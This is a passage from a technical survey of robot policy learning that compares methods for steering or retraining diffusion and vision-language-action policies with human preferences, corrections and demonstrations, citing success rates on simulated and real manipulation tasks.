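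In a block-stacking simulation, users sketched which block the arm should pick up next. Ranking a batch of sampled plans produced a valid motion every time, but picked the intended block in only 33% of trials because the batch often lacked a plan for that block. Guided diffusion picked the intended block in 86% of trials, but only 15% of its motions succeeded. When the experimenters switched the guidance off for the second half of denoising, the arm picked the intended block in 83% of trials, its motion succeeded in 84%, and both happened in 67%. The early denoising steps determine which block the arm goes to, and the later ones fill in the details of the path. Without guidance in the later steps, the policy returned to the straight movements in its training data.

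The other results come from a maze, where users' sketches could run through walls. Each method generated 32 paths per trial. With the diffusion policy, ranking reduced the distance between the sketch and the nearest path from 0.27 to 0.16 and left collisions at 1%. Guided diffusion reached 0.11 with 6% collisions, and stochastic sampling reached 0.10 with 1%. With another policy, ACT, the distance stayed at 0.26 after ranking because the policy produced almost the same path every time.

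Wang and colleagues explain the difference between guided diffusion and stochastic sampling in terms of sums and products of distributions. In the mug task, one number can describe the wrist's rotation, where +1 is a half turn and −1 is no turn, and the policy produces values close to one or the other. A user indicates 0.4. Summing the policy's distribution and the user's puts some probability around 0.4, where no demonstrator left the handle. Their product is high only where both are high, so it is almost zero at 0.4, where the policy's probability is almost zero, and only the values near +1 and −1 remain. Their distances from 0.4 are 0.6 and 1.4. Weighting each by exp(−distance) gives +1 a share of 69%, and making the steering five times stronger gives it 98%. This is the reweighting formula with the negative distance as the score.

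Both methods add gradients, but they behave differently. Adding the gradients of two log-probabilities gives the gradient of the log of their product. During denoising, however, the policy's gradient is that of a blurred version of its distribution, and blurring a product gives a different result from multiplying the blurred distributions. Guided diffusion takes one step at each noise level, so the mismatch persists as the noise decreases. According to Wang and colleagues, its samples end up closer to the sum of the two distributions. Stochastic sampling takes several noisy steps at each level (four in the maze), which lets the sample settle where both distributions are high before the noise decreases.

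### Changing the goal instead of the policy

*Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) uses preferences to adjust a policy's input. The policy receives its goal as a list of numbers, normally produced by encoding a prompt. The method freezes the policy, collects roughly 100 rollouts, labels the best as preferred and the worst as rejected, and uses the DPO loss to adjust only the goal's numbers. If the words "handle outward" produce a poor encoding, the method can find a better one that corresponds to no phrase a person would write.

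The main tests used the video game Minecraft, where an agent gathers materials, makes tools and explores. Across 17 tasks, tuning the goal improved two pretrained policies by a relative average of 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. Low starting scores inflate these averages. Success on one GROOT task rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a relative gain of 517%, while success on another rose from 77.4% to 85.8%, a relative gain of 10.9%.

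Zhao and colleagues discarded tasks with a success rate of zero when choosing the test set, but a few remained for STEVE-1. It started at zero on two tasks in familiar surroundings and on three in altered ones, and stayed at zero in all five cases. GROOT had some success on the same tasks, so they were possible in the game. Preference learning needs some successful rollouts to use as preferred examples, and Zhao and colleagues write that the base model must have "at least a marginal capability to execute the task".

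In familiar surroundings, tuning the goal while leaving the policy frozen raised GROOT's success on one task from 42.0% to 57.2%. Training the whole network on the preferences raised it somewhat more, to 62.2%. In altered surroundings, tuning the goal did better than full training by 13.4%. On the first task, success fell to 18.2% when the goal was tuned only to imitate the preferred rollouts, so the rejected rollouts evidently carried useful information about what to avoid.

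These results are good evidence about elicitation but weak evidence about contact, because Minecraft has no gripper that can slip. The team later applied the method to OpenVLA on LIBERO-goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, by tuning the numbers that represent the words of the instruction. It beat a PPO-based method and matched GRAPE, another preference method. The preferred rollouts were the successful ones, so the experiment tested whether tuning could raise task success, not whether it could satisfy a preference about how the arm moves.

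### The case that the skill is already there

The reweighting argument would matter little if policies already contained most of the motions people want. *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this view. A robot that can put an object in the middle of a table may miss when placing it near the edge, or may collide with something new beside it. Liu, Singh and colleagues argue that such failures "rarely reflect missing motor skills". In their account, imitation learning ties each motion to the positions and instructions in its training data, so the robot has the skill but can't apply it in a slightly different scene, and retraining would teach the policy something it can already do.

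Other experiments support part of this view. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a small network on the successes and failures of a frozen π0.5 policy. At each decision the policy drew two action chunks, and the network picked the one more likely to lead to success. On three real tasks, average success rose from 44.7% to 67.3%, so the policy had evidently been producing better actions than the ones it executed. On four simulated tasks the gain was smaller, from 78.8% to 82.3%, a difference of about one and a half standard errors with 600 episodes per method. Choosing between the two chunks at random gave 77.5%, so drawing an extra sample without a good scorer didn't help.

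Du and Song (2025) tested *DynaGuide* on behaviours that the base policy seldom produces. The method uses a separate model to predict where an action will lead and adds a gradient towards the wanted outcome during denoising. It produced these behaviours more successfully than picking the best of several samples did, so rarity limits guidance less than it limits selection. However, the base policy could already produce these behaviours, and the prediction model had learned from additional robot data. Du and Song also report steering a real robot towards a new behaviour and credit the additional data, so the base policy and the stated goal didn't supply all the information needed.

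VLS combines guidance with selection. A vision-language model identifies the relevant objects, divides the task into stages and writes a short program for each stage that scores a proposed motion. VLS follows the gradient of this score during denoising. Early on, it pushes the samples apart to keep them varied. Later, it repeatedly copies the high-scoring samples and drops the rest, using weights proportional to exp(score), the same exponential factor as in the reweighting formula.

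VLS raised the average success of a frozen π0.5 policy from 23.7% to 36.8% on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that moves objects or changes the task after training. Each task was run for 20 episodes. The largest gains came in the suite that varies the objects, where success rose from 10.5% to 41.0% on changed tasks and from 16.0% to 45.0% with moved objects. On CALVIN, another simulator, VLS reached 94% on tasks with coloured cubes and 87% on tasks with a drawer, switch, button or door. These rates were 7.4 and 9.6 times those of the unsteered policy, which implies that it succeeded about 13% and 9% of the time.

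However, the CALVIN test could hardly have revealed a missing skill. Du and Song use the same two groups of tasks and say their base policy attempts the valid behaviours about equally often. Such a policy opens the drawer in only a small share of rollouts because it attempts the switch, door or cube tasks in the others. If the policy in the VLS tests behaves the same way, its 9% mostly reflects how often it happens to choose the requested task. The increase to 87% would then show very good steering among skills the policy already had.

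When Liu and colleagues removed the gradient from VLS and kept the other components, success fell almost to zero. This is lower than independent sampling would suggest, since a policy that produces the wanted behaviour 9% of the time would produce it at least once in ten rollouts about 61% of the time. The difference may arise because VLS selects among short chunks rather than whole rollouts. If the arm is already heading for the switch, all ten chunks may continue towards it, however often the policy produces the drawer behaviour over whole rollouts. Only the gradient can redirect the arm in that state.

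LIBERO-PRO is a better test because many tasks still fail after steering. VLS removed about 17% of the π0.5 policy's failures, and the steered policy failed 63% of the time. Some of these failures may come from a bad scoring program or weak guidance, and others from a motion that the policy cannot make. The success rates don't distinguish between these causes, so they don't show that missing skill is rare.

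On a real arm, VLS averaged 69% on familiar tasks, 19 points above π0.5 alone. When a mug that was new to the policy replaced a banana, π0.5 alone scored 0 and VLS scored 40%. A correct grasp earned half credit, so over 20 trials the 40% could reflect 8 complete placements, or 16 grasps with no placement. Eight placements would be better evidence that the policy already had the complete skill and only needed steering. Either way, the policy could do something useful with a mug it had seemed unable to handle.

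Liu and colleagues' claim is about familiar tasks in mildly changed scenes, and the evidence supports it reasonably well. None of their tests requires as much precision as the charger task in ContactBench, which π0.5 mostly failed even after training on that task alone.

### Ranking requirements while steering

Steering can also spoil a motion that the policy would otherwise have carried out well. A common safeguard is to add the preference and the physical requirements into one score with fixed weights. Jia and How object that fixed weights allow a strong enough preference to outweigh a physical requirement. For example, a delivery robot may score higher by driving at a kerb it can't climb if that route avoids a long enough stretch of lawn.

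They rank the requirements lexicographically, which means that a lower-priority requirement never justifies a worse result on a higher one. Let g be a cost for physically infeasible motion and f a cost for violating the preference. At each update, the method moves the trajectory a small step against the direction

d = ∇f + λ·∇g, with λ = max( (φ − ∇f·∇g) / |∇g|², 0 )

φ is the decrease in g that the update must achieve, and it is zero once g is zero. If following the preference already meets that requirement, λ is zero and the method leaves the preference gradient alone. Otherwise it adds just enough correction. For example, take ∇f = (2, 0), ∇g = (−1, 1) and φ = 0. Following ∇f alone would increase g. The formula gives λ = 1 and d = (1, 1), which still reduces f and leaves g unchanged for a small enough step.

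The policy produces 16 candidates. The method first keeps those close to the lowest feasibility cost and, of these, the ones that best satisfy the preference. In navigation, it then keeps those that make the most progress.

The table shows their results for a simulated delivery robot that should stay off lawns and for π0 on LIBERO, where the arm should keep the objects it carries away from other items. The delivery figures are averages over three runs of 60 episodes. For the weighted sum, they show the best result from three settings on each measure.

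| Measure | Base policy | Selection only | Weighted sum | Ranked steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery: goals reached, out of 60 | 44.3 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 56.0 |
| Delivery: metres on lawn | 9.24 | 7.01 | 6.34 | 2.60 |
| LIBERO: task success | 72% | 79% | 78% | 81% |
| LIBERO: metres carried too close | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.348 | 0.355 |

On LIBERO, selection alone raised task success but left the preference violation almost unchanged. The 16 candidates differed in how well they worked, but apparently not much in how far they stayed from the other objects. Changing the paths reduced the violation by 13%, compared with 72% for the lawn.

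One likely reason for the difference is how easily each robot can execute an edited path. For the delivery robot, Jia and How edit the route after denoising, and a separate controller drives along the result. The edited route can be one the base policy would not have produced, so this goes beyond reweighting. The robot drove about 10 metres further per episode, on routes that selection never found. For the arm, they had to limit each edit to 4 mm because its controller could not carry out larger ones.

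Ranking made less difference on LIBERO, where a well-tuned weighted sum did as well. Jia and How expected this, since cost values vary less between short tabletop tasks than between short and long delivery routes. Ranking's advantage there is that it is easier to tune. In another test, an arm had to move a rod between six fixed posts along a requested route. Ranked steering succeeded every time with its main setting anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000, while the weighted sum did so only at a weight of 1.

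Ranked steering still failed in 12 of the 180 delivery episodes. Three of these failures were due to simulator faults. In another three, steering led the robot along locally favourable ground into a dead end, from which it couldn't climb back onto the pavement. In the remaining six, the goal lay behind the robot. The base policy can only represent goals in front of it, so it received the wrong direction and wandered, and adjusting its proposed paths did not correct the error.

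## Moving a policy beyond its initial behaviour with repeated feedback

Steering a frozen policy can only bring out motions close to those it already produces. *PrefPI* (preference-guided policy iteration), from September 2026, tests whether preferences can take a robot further if the policy is retrained after every round of feedback. The user only ranks the robot's rollouts, and nobody demonstrates the wanted motion. The aim is to produce behaviour outside the starting policy's effective support, such as carrying a cube almost twice as high as usual on its way to a plate.

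### One round of PrefPI

The procedure for π0.5 is as follows, with the settings from the simulated tests:

1. The current policy performs 40 rollouts.
2. The user ranks the successful ones. The top 40% go into a store of preferred rollouts, which holds 40 and drops the oldest when it is full.
3. Every successful rollout, preferred or not, goes into a second store that also keeps the successes from earlier rounds.
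4. Training continues from the current weights on both stores. The network sees the plain instruction with rollouts from the general store, and the same instruction with a special marker in front of it with preferred rollouts.
5. The next policy extrapolates from the network's output without the marker through its output with the marker, and performs the next 40 rollouts.

The network therefore has a conditional branch, which is given the marker and imitates the preferred rollouts, and an unconditional branch, which runs without the marker and imitates all successful rollouts.

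The extrapolation is called classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed it for image generators. They trained one network on labelled images and randomly removed the label some of the time, so the network learned to generate both a particular breed of dog and images in general. To get a more typical example of the breed, they moved each denoising step away from the unlabelled prediction and past the labelled one. PrefPI does this with the velocities of a flow-matching policy:

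v = v_all + w · (v_preferred − v_all)

At w = 0 the robot behaves like the unconditional branch, and at w = 1 like the conditional branch. Above 1, its behaviour moves beyond the preferred rollouts in the direction that separates them from the other rollouts. The π0.5 experiments used w = 5.

For example, suppose the heights at which a robot carries a cube follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. The highest 40% of rollouts average about 11 cm. If the trained unconditional and conditional branches produce equally wide bell curves centred on 10 and 11 cm, guidance at w = 5 centres the next policy on 10 + 5 · (11 − 10) = 15 cm. The first policy would reach that height about once in 3.5 million attempts. A real conditional branch would probably produce a narrower curve because it imitates a selected group, and that would make the jump smaller.

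### How repeated rounds escape the reweighting argument

The reweighting argument assumed that the base policy stays fixed. PrefPI drops this premise, since each round's policy becomes the base for the next.

Repeated rounds of feedback help even if each round only reweights motions the policy already produces. Suppose each round keeps exactly the top 40% of the previous round's motions, in the same proportions. After ten rounds, the policy produces only the best of its original motions, those that first made up about one rollout in 9,500. The ten rounds take 400 rollouts in total. Drawing all 400 from the original policy would have given only a 4% chance of seeing at least one such motion.

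Exact reweighting leaves a motion with zero probability at zero, however many rounds the robot runs. But a trained network only approximates this reweighting by fitting a smooth function to a few dozen rollouts, so it also gives some probability to similar motions that none of them contained. Guidance then pushes the policy further in the same direction. If some of the new motions succeed, they enter the stores, and the next round starts from there.

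The theory in *PrefPI* covers less than this. It builds on Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), who showed in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* that ideal guidance turns a policy p into

new probability ∝ p · (p_preferred/p)^w

For PrefPI, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the chance that a rollout of a given quality ranks in the top 40%. That chance never falls as quality rises, so stronger guidance can't lower the average quality. This guarantee covers the direction of the change but not its size, and it assumes that the unconditional branch matches the current policy. In practice, that branch also learns from earlier rounds.

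The ideal formula also only reweights the current policy, and does so weakly. In a batch of 40, rollouts at 13 cm and 15 cm are both almost certain to make the top 16, so the formula barely distinguishes between them. With the bell curve above and w = 5, exact reweighting gives an average of about 11.1 cm, compared with 15 cm for the extrapolation. Frans and colleagues met a similar puzzle when they used a yes-or-no label for good actions. Raising w improved performance, even though the ideal result for such a label is the same at every positive w.

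Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that guidance does not sample from the reweighted distribution. In one of their examples, the data fall into two intervals, one on each side of zero, and guidance steers towards the right-hand one. Exact reweighting would give the same result at any strength, but guidance moves the samples towards the far end of the interval, away from the other one. The cause is the mismatch between blurred distributions that also affects the guided diffusion tested by Wang and colleagues. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CFG-Policy*, describe the same gap for robot policies, where the formula holds at each noise level separately but the levels do not necessarily form one consistent process.

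Chidambaram and colleagues also constructed cases in which an arbitrarily small error in the network pushes strongly guided samples outside the training data. An image generator then produces distorted pictures. But a robot must leave its training data to lift a cube higher than ever before, so the same overshoot can produce either the desired arc or a dropped cube. PrefPI relies on the success check in the next round to tell these outcomes apart.

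### How far the behaviour moved

In the real-world experiments, a WidowX arm had to pick up a red cube and put it on a plate. The simulated experiments used π0.5 on LIBERO tasks.

| Setting and preference | Change | Rollouts collected |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm, carry the cube higher | 10.7 to 19.8 cm | 150, in 3 rounds |
| Real arm, finish sooner | 19.8 to 10.8 s | 150, in 5 rounds |
| Real arm, throw the cube farther | about 4.5 times the distance | 30 per round |
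| Simulation, lift a bowl higher | 65% higher | 320 |
| Simulation, push a plate farther in one direction | 106% farther | 200 |
| Simulation, finish sooner (three tasks) | 25% to 38% faster | 400 per task |

(The introduction to *PrefPI* gives larger simulated shifts, from about 15 to 37 cm in height and from 4 to 12 cm sideways, which don't match these percentages.)

On the real arm, success stayed above 90% in most rounds for all three preferences. But the gain in height levelled off quickly. Three more rounds raised it only from 19.8 to 20.4 cm.

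On the real arm, 19.8 cm is roughly three standard deviations above the starting policy's mean height, because the initial heights had a standard deviation of 27.2% of the mean, or about 2.9 cm. If the heights followed a bell curve, the starting policy would have reached 19.8 cm about once in 1,100 rollouts. Picking the best of 50 samples would almost always miss it, but it isn't wildly outside the original range. The simulated result is stronger evidence that training moved the policy beyond its initial behaviour. The initial spread in the simulated detour tests was only 6.8% of the mean, so a 65% rise is more than nine standard deviations. Plotted trajectories from before and after training barely overlap.

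In the simulated height test, the ranking used the bowl's measured height, so it had none of the inconsistency of a person judging videos. Real users will probably need more rollouts to get the same shift in behaviour, especially for preferences that are harder to measure than height.

### Comparison with other methods

The same team compared PrefPI with four alternatives on RoboMimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. All methods started from the same diffusion policy for each task. In each round, every method received the same number of preference labels on new rollouts from its own latest policy. The comparison is more informative because every method received repeated feedback.

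**Filtered behaviour cloning**, which fine-tunes the policy on the preferred rollouts without guidance, hardly changed the behaviour. The bell-curve example shows one likely reason. Keeping the top 40% raises the average by about one standard deviation but also shrinks the spread to 56% of its previous value, so each round has less variety to select from. If each new policy is a bell curve fitted to the last selection, the average rises from 10 cm to 11.0, 11.5 and then 11.8 cm, and never exceeds about 12.2 cm. PrefPI counters this shrinkage by training its unconditional branch on all past successes and by extrapolating beyond the selected group.

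DSRL, which only chooses the frozen policy's starting noise, also moved the behaviour very little. However, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, report cases where it raised success on real robots from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 episodes. They say it depends on the base policy being "steerable". If some starting noise leads to a good action, DSRL can find it quickly; otherwise, no choice of noise will help.

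DPO shifted the behaviour noticeably, but always less than PrefPI did. The DPO loss can fall simply because the network gets worse at reproducing the rejected rollouts, even if it gets no better at reproducing the preferred ones. The team first had to stabilise DPO by capping how much this could lower the loss.

*FDPP* (2025) fits a reward model to the preferences and then fine-tunes the diffusion policy with PPO. It collected an additional 50 rollouts per round for reinforcement learning, so it used about twice as many in total as PrefPI.

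PrefPI achieved the largest shift on two of the three tasks, dropping a can farther to one side and finishing sooner. FDPP made no meaningful progress on speed. In the third task, LiftDetour, the goal was for the gripper to take a wider detour on its way to an object. FDPP produced a larger detour than PrefPI and had a higher success rate, while PrefPI's success rate fell to roughly 30%.

These results are averages over five seeds. PrefPI's developers ran the comparison and implemented the alternatives themselves, so the margins may be smaller in independent tests. Filtered cloning did poorly even though it also got fresh feedback every round, which suggests that repeated feedback isn't enough and that guidance accounted for much of the improvement.

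### The cost in task success

Success also fell in tasks other than LiftDetour. In most of the simulated π0.5 experiments, the early rounds produced about half of the total shift in behaviour while success stayed above 90%. The later rounds produced the other half and lowered success by 20% to 30%. A user can therefore have the bowl carried a little higher with almost no loss of success, but the largest possible detour brings more drops and misses.

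The developers trace the LiftDetour collapse to a lack of variety in the starting policy. Across 250 rollouts, its detours averaged 1.90 cm with a standard deviation of 0.022 cm. If they followed a bell curve, the preferred rollouts would have been only about 0.2 mm wider than average. That leaves guidance little to extrapolate, and other accidental differences between the two groups could easily mask it.

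They then tested this explanation directly by building two starting policies for carrying a bowl to a stove, each from 100 synthetic demonstrations centred on a height of 15 cm. One policy's demonstrations were spread evenly over 12.5 to 17.5 cm, and the other's over 14 to 16 cm. Everything else was the same, and the results cover three seeds.

| Starting policy | Heights demonstrated | Height after PrefPI | Success |
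|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 12.5–17.5 cm | about 24 cm | above 85% |
| Narrow | 14–16 cm | about 20 cm | roughly 50% |

The two policies ended about 6.5 cm and 4 cm above their highest demonstrations, but the narrow one often failed the task at its new height. *PrefPI* gives two possible explanations. The first is that a policy trained on varied heights generalises better to heights it has never seen. It has learned to grasp, carry and release along a range of arcs, so a slightly higher arc is less unfamiliar. The second is that guidance gets a clearer direction when the preferred rollouts differ visibly from the rest. The success figures fit the first explanation, and the heights fit both.

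Three seeds on one task are limited evidence, but the advice takes little effort to follow. A team that expects users to want higher or lower paths could vary the path height when it collects demonstrations, even before it knows which height they will prefer.

### Did the robot gain a skill?

The real-robot experiments started from a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations. The released model succeeded in 0% of attempts at the cube task and needed this fine-tuning before it could be steered.

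PrefPI could not have replaced those demonstrations. When run with π0.5, it ranks only successful rollouts. If no rollout succeeds, both stores stay empty, leaving no data to train on. The user can't help by ranking heights or speeds, because a cube the gripper never picked up has no transport height.

Part of the improvement attributed to preferences in the headline numbers also comes from the success labels, which identify the higher arcs in each round that still ended with the cube on the plate. The robot is therefore learning partly through ordinary practice, by trying a slightly harder version of the motion and imitating the attempts that worked. Anyone who wants to use the method at home needs a person or sensor to judge success as well as preference.

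Height, speed and distance also require little precision. For the cube, any arc higher than the previous ones counts as progress, and an error of 2 cm at the top does no harm. The grasp and the size of the plate stay the same. The robot learned a different movement between picking up the cube and placing it on the plate, both of which it could already do.

The speed result is closer to a gain in skill. Halving the time left the arm less room to correct a poor approach, and it still succeeded in most attempts. But much of the time saved could have come from dropping pauses in the demonstrations rather than from faster contact, and the available results don't separate the two.

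Throwing is the best candidate for a new behaviour, because a pick-and-place policy normally opens its gripper when the arm is nearly still. The initial policy barely threw the cube, but after 14 rounds it threw the cube much farther, which requires opening the fingers while the arm is moving. However, the score depended only on distance and there was no target to hit, so a release 50 milliseconds early might have shortened the throw by a few centimetres without making the attempt a failure.

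None of the large shifts required more precision than the starting policy had. A separate experiment on three RoboMimic tasks (Lift, Can and Square, the last of which involves fitting a nut over a peg) comes closest to testing whether feedback can add precision. The developers stopped training early, so that each policy succeeded about half of the time, and then preferred successful rollouts to failed ones. PrefPI raised success on all three tasks within five rounds. Filtered cloning did about as well, and slightly better on Lift and Can, as the reweighting argument predicts when half of the attempts already succeed. Succeeding more reliably is an improvement in skill, but the tolerance stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether either method could teach a policy to fit a nut that it had never fitted.

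A preference for precise placement would also be harder to satisfy than one for carrying the cube higher, because it requires reducing the scatter around a target rather than shifting an average. Guidance can reduce scatter that comes from the policy's sampling. But if the scatter comes from the cube slipping as the fingers open, the best placements are partly lucky, and imitating the actions behind them reproduces the scatter. An experiment could test this by having users prefer cubes nearer the centre of the plate and measuring the error in millimetres after each round.

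### Recombining skills with separate rewards

Freeform Preference Learning, which Torne and colleagues published in June 2026, instead gets new behaviour by conditioning the policy on a separate score for each criterion that people named. With π0.5, the scores are text after the instruction. A prompt for the toast task contains "put the toast in the plate", followed by entries such as "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1", where zero is the average over all the data. Like PrefPI, the method can run in rounds. In each round, the new policy produces rollouts, people compare them, and both the reward model and the policy train again.

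Torne and colleagues tested it on four real tasks with a Franka arm, using 20 rollouts per method. The table includes two baselines. Filtered cloning imitates the demonstrations and the successful rollouts. "One overall preference" uses the same reward-conditioned training, but people judge only which rollout is better overall, and the total number of labels is about the same.

| Task | Separate criteria | Filtered cloning | One overall preference |
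|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 94% | 65% | 77% |
| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 29% | 19% |
| Average | 75% | 37% | 34% |

The average is 38 points above filtered cloning, the best baseline. The cube task inflates this gap somewhat. It has three bowls, and filtered cloning has no input indicating which one the user wants, so its 29% is close to chance. The gain on this task comes from elicitation. Without the cube task, the averages are 73% and 40%, still a gap of 33 points.

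Several things probably contributed to that gap. A single overall label is ambiguous when one rollout uses the spatula but drops the toast, and the other delivers it safely with bare gripper fingers. With separate labels, each rollout can get credit for what it did well, so the policy can learn from partial successes that filtered cloning would discard. Repeated rounds also let people change what they asked for. In the shorts-folding task, they first judged whether each fold happened, and later judged wrinkles and the alignment of the finished garment. The figures therefore show that richer feedback improved task performance, but they combine the effects of better selection, better elicitation and more practice.

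In the simulated test called bimodal square, a robot arm has to put a nut on one of two pegs. The 200 demonstrations include fast and slow placements on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. People compared 100 pairs of rollouts on speed and choice of peg. Torne and colleagues then tested whether the policy could produce a fast placement on the right peg, a combination that no demonstration contained.

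On the right-hand peg, the new policy succeeded in every attempt and took 253 time units on average. A policy that imitated the demonstrations without any preferences took 348 and reached that peg 73% of the time. Policies trained on one overall preference took 392 to 396, depending on the number of labels. On the left-hand peg, the new policy took 242, so it was almost as fast on the right-hand peg, which had no fast demonstrations, as on the left-hand one, which did.

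This policy did something its demonstrators had not done, and the preference labels made it possible. Without separate scores for speed and peg, the network would have had no way to learn that "fast" means the same thing in both places. But each part of the new motion was in the data. The slow demonstrations showed how to reach the right peg and lower the nut onto it, and the left-peg ones showed how to do nearly the same thing quickly. The network only had to assume that the two vary independently, which was true here. (It also worked from exact object positions instead of camera images, and that removes one common source of error.)

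This kind of recombination puts known parts together in a new way, whereas acquiring a skill adds a part that was missing. Suppose the right peg had been thicker, so that the nut fitted with a tenth of the clearance. The left-peg data would still show how to move fast, but nothing in the dataset would show how to feel for the peg or correct a small tilt at that clearance. The network could still interpret the two scores in a request for high speed and the right peg, but it couldn't manage the contact.

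PrefPI's higher arcs fall between the two cases. They go beyond the demonstrated range, which is more than recombination, but they continue a trend already present in the demonstrations. Both methods do best when the data vary along the dimension the user cares about. If the demonstrations had been slow for both pegs, Freeform Preference Learning would have had no fast motion to transfer. Similarly, PrefPI had very little to extrapolate from in LiftDetour because the demonstrated detours were nearly identical.

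Retraining can build precise contact skills when the feedback is about the contact itself. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes all of a generative policy's weights by reinforcement learning on task rewards. In simulation, it reached state-of-the-art results on tasks that include high-precision insertion, and it brought some poorly trained policies to near-full success with no expert data in the replay buffer. The researchers found that methods such as steering the noise or cloning the best actions learn faster if the base policy already covers good actions, but struggle to explore new behaviour. For insertion, the reward depends on whether the part goes in, and the robot has to try many times to learn how to insert it. A ranking of finished rollouts by height or speed contains no information about insertion, but an operator who corrects the robot's movement can supply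 it directly.

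## Improving precision with preferences, corrections and demonstrations

A person who picks one rollout over another may be judging how the robot did the task or whether it did the task at all. If both rollouts end with the mug on the shelf, the choice expresses an execution preference, but if the mug fell in one of them, the choice works as a success label. Success labels can make an unreliable skill more reliable, as they did for PrefPI's half-competent policies. Style preferences don't improve reliability and can even reduce it. In a 2023 study of simulated dexterous hands, tuning policies towards motion that people found human-like lowered success by 8%.

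A preference between two successful rollouts can still contain information about skill. For example, if two plugs both go in but one scrapes along the socket first, a person who picks the cleaner insertion is also picking the smaller alignment error.

The policy's success rate determines how often a comparison pairs a success with a failure. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a random pair contains one of each with probability 2p(1 − p). That is half of all pairs when p is 50%, fewer than one in ten when p is 95% or 5%, and none when the policy never succeeds. If the policy nearly always succeeds, an operator can make up for the shortage of such pairs by stepping in only when the robot is about to fail. A policy that rarely or never succeeds usually needs somebody to demonstrate the motion.

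### How much information a comparison contains

A comparison between two rollouts provides at most one bit of information. It provides the full bit when both rollouts are equally likely to be picked, and less when one is more likely. If a reward model correctly gives one rollout a 77% chance of being picked, the answer provides about 0.78 bits on average.

Suppose a robot has to learn where to hold a peg before lowering it. The right position lies somewhere in a square 64 mm across, and the robot needs to know it to the nearest millimetre. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 candidate positions, so singling one out takes at least 12 comparisons, even if each comparison rules out half of the remaining candidates. Learning the peg's rotation to the nearest degree within a 64-degree range takes another six. A single demonstration records both the position and the rotation, along with the path to them.

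Robot actions contain far more than three values. In the two-armed system described below under FlowPRO, each step has 20 numbers for position, rotation and gripper width. One second of motion has 50 steps, or 1,000 numbers. Many of these numbers are nearly redundant because the motion is smooth, but together they still contain much more than one bit of information.

This comparison is slightly unfair to preferences, because the person's answer comes with two recorded rollouts full of motion data and indicates which one to copy. If one rollout shows a successful insertion, that one-bit answer can be very useful. If both fail, the person can still pick the closer attempt, a distinction that a plain success label can't express, but neither rollout shows how to finish the insertion. One drawback of demonstrations is that they also record hesitations and detours the person didn't mean to teach.

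### Preference training for insertion

*VTLA* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of preference learning on a fine contact skill. Its model puts pegs into holes using a wrist camera and touch sensors on the fingertips. It learned from 28,000 simulated examples with clearances of 0.6 to 2.0 mm. In each test, the gripper holds the peg above the hole with a random offset and rotation, then lowers it. If the peg hits the rim, the gripper lifts it, the model predicts a correction, and the robot tries again, up to 15 times. The model therefore mainly has to estimate the misalignment rather than control force through one continuous push.

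The model outputs each action as a series of tokens, and ordinary token training ignores how far a predicted action is from the correct one. A prediction that is 0.1 mm off can incur the same loss as one that is 1 mm off. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to correct this. They sampled different actions from the trained model for the same example and labelled those closer to the known correct action as preferred, without any human comparisons.

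Training with DPO on 2,400 preference examples made almost no difference on familiar examples. The share of predictions that were right in both directions and in rotation went from 47.5% to 47.3%. On unfamiliar examples, that share rose from 27.0% to 31.2%, while position errors fell by about 12% and rotation errors by 7%. Training on 1,000 preference examples worked equally well.

The test with and without DPO measured only predicted actions, so it doesn't show how much DPO improved peg insertion. In simulation with 0.6 mm of clearance, the finished model, with touch and DPO, inserted a square peg in 90% of 50 tests, compared with 80% for a camera-only model. The camera-only model apparently had no DPO stage, so the difference could come from touch, DPO or both. Before DPO, the model with touch was less accurate on unfamiliar examples than the camera-only model, at 27.0% against 29.5%.

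On a real arm, the finished model inserted the square peg at the same clearance in 19 of 20 trials, although it had trained only in simulation. Preferences probably contributed only a small part of this success, because the correct actions were already in the training data and DPO helped the model make better use of them. A harder test would have people compare insertions when nobody knows the correct action.

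### From whole rollouts to interventions

Early work applied preferences to whole rollouts or actions. GRAPE (2024) adapted DPO to VLAs by contrasting successful rollouts with failed ones. DeformPAM (2024) used people's comparisons to score several candidate actions for handling soft objects, then executed the best one.

Contrasting whole rollouts has two weaknesses. First, a failed rollout may consist mostly of good actions. If a 1,000-step rollout goes wrong only in the last 20 steps, 98% of the rejected actions were fine. Second, GRAPE needs pairs of rollouts that start from the same conditions, and a real robot that has knocked over a cup can't simply go back and try again. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels individual actions as desirable or undesirable, without pairing them.

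As in PreferenceFlow, the labels come from an operator who takes over when the robot gets into trouble. The operator's actions and the robot's own count as desirable, except for the robot's actions in the ten steps before each takeover, which count as undesirable. Training raises the probability of desirable actions relative to the starting policy and lowers that of undesirable ones, with a term that discourages the policy from drifting too far. Training also gives extra weight to desirable actions that the policy currently predicts badly and to undesirable ones that it comes close to producing.

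Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on 300 demonstrations for four simulated tasks, then collected 50 rollouts with interventions for each task. On a real arm, they used 100 demonstrations and 20 such rollouts to teach the model to fit a square part onto a stick. They also tested the arm with the stick moved, with a new tablecloth and with a stick of another colour. The last column averages the results of those three tests.

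| Method | Simulation, four tasks | Real insertion, usual scene | Real insertion, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40.5% | 65% | 20% |
| Imitation of the same interventions (DAgger) | 39.0% | 65% | 15% |
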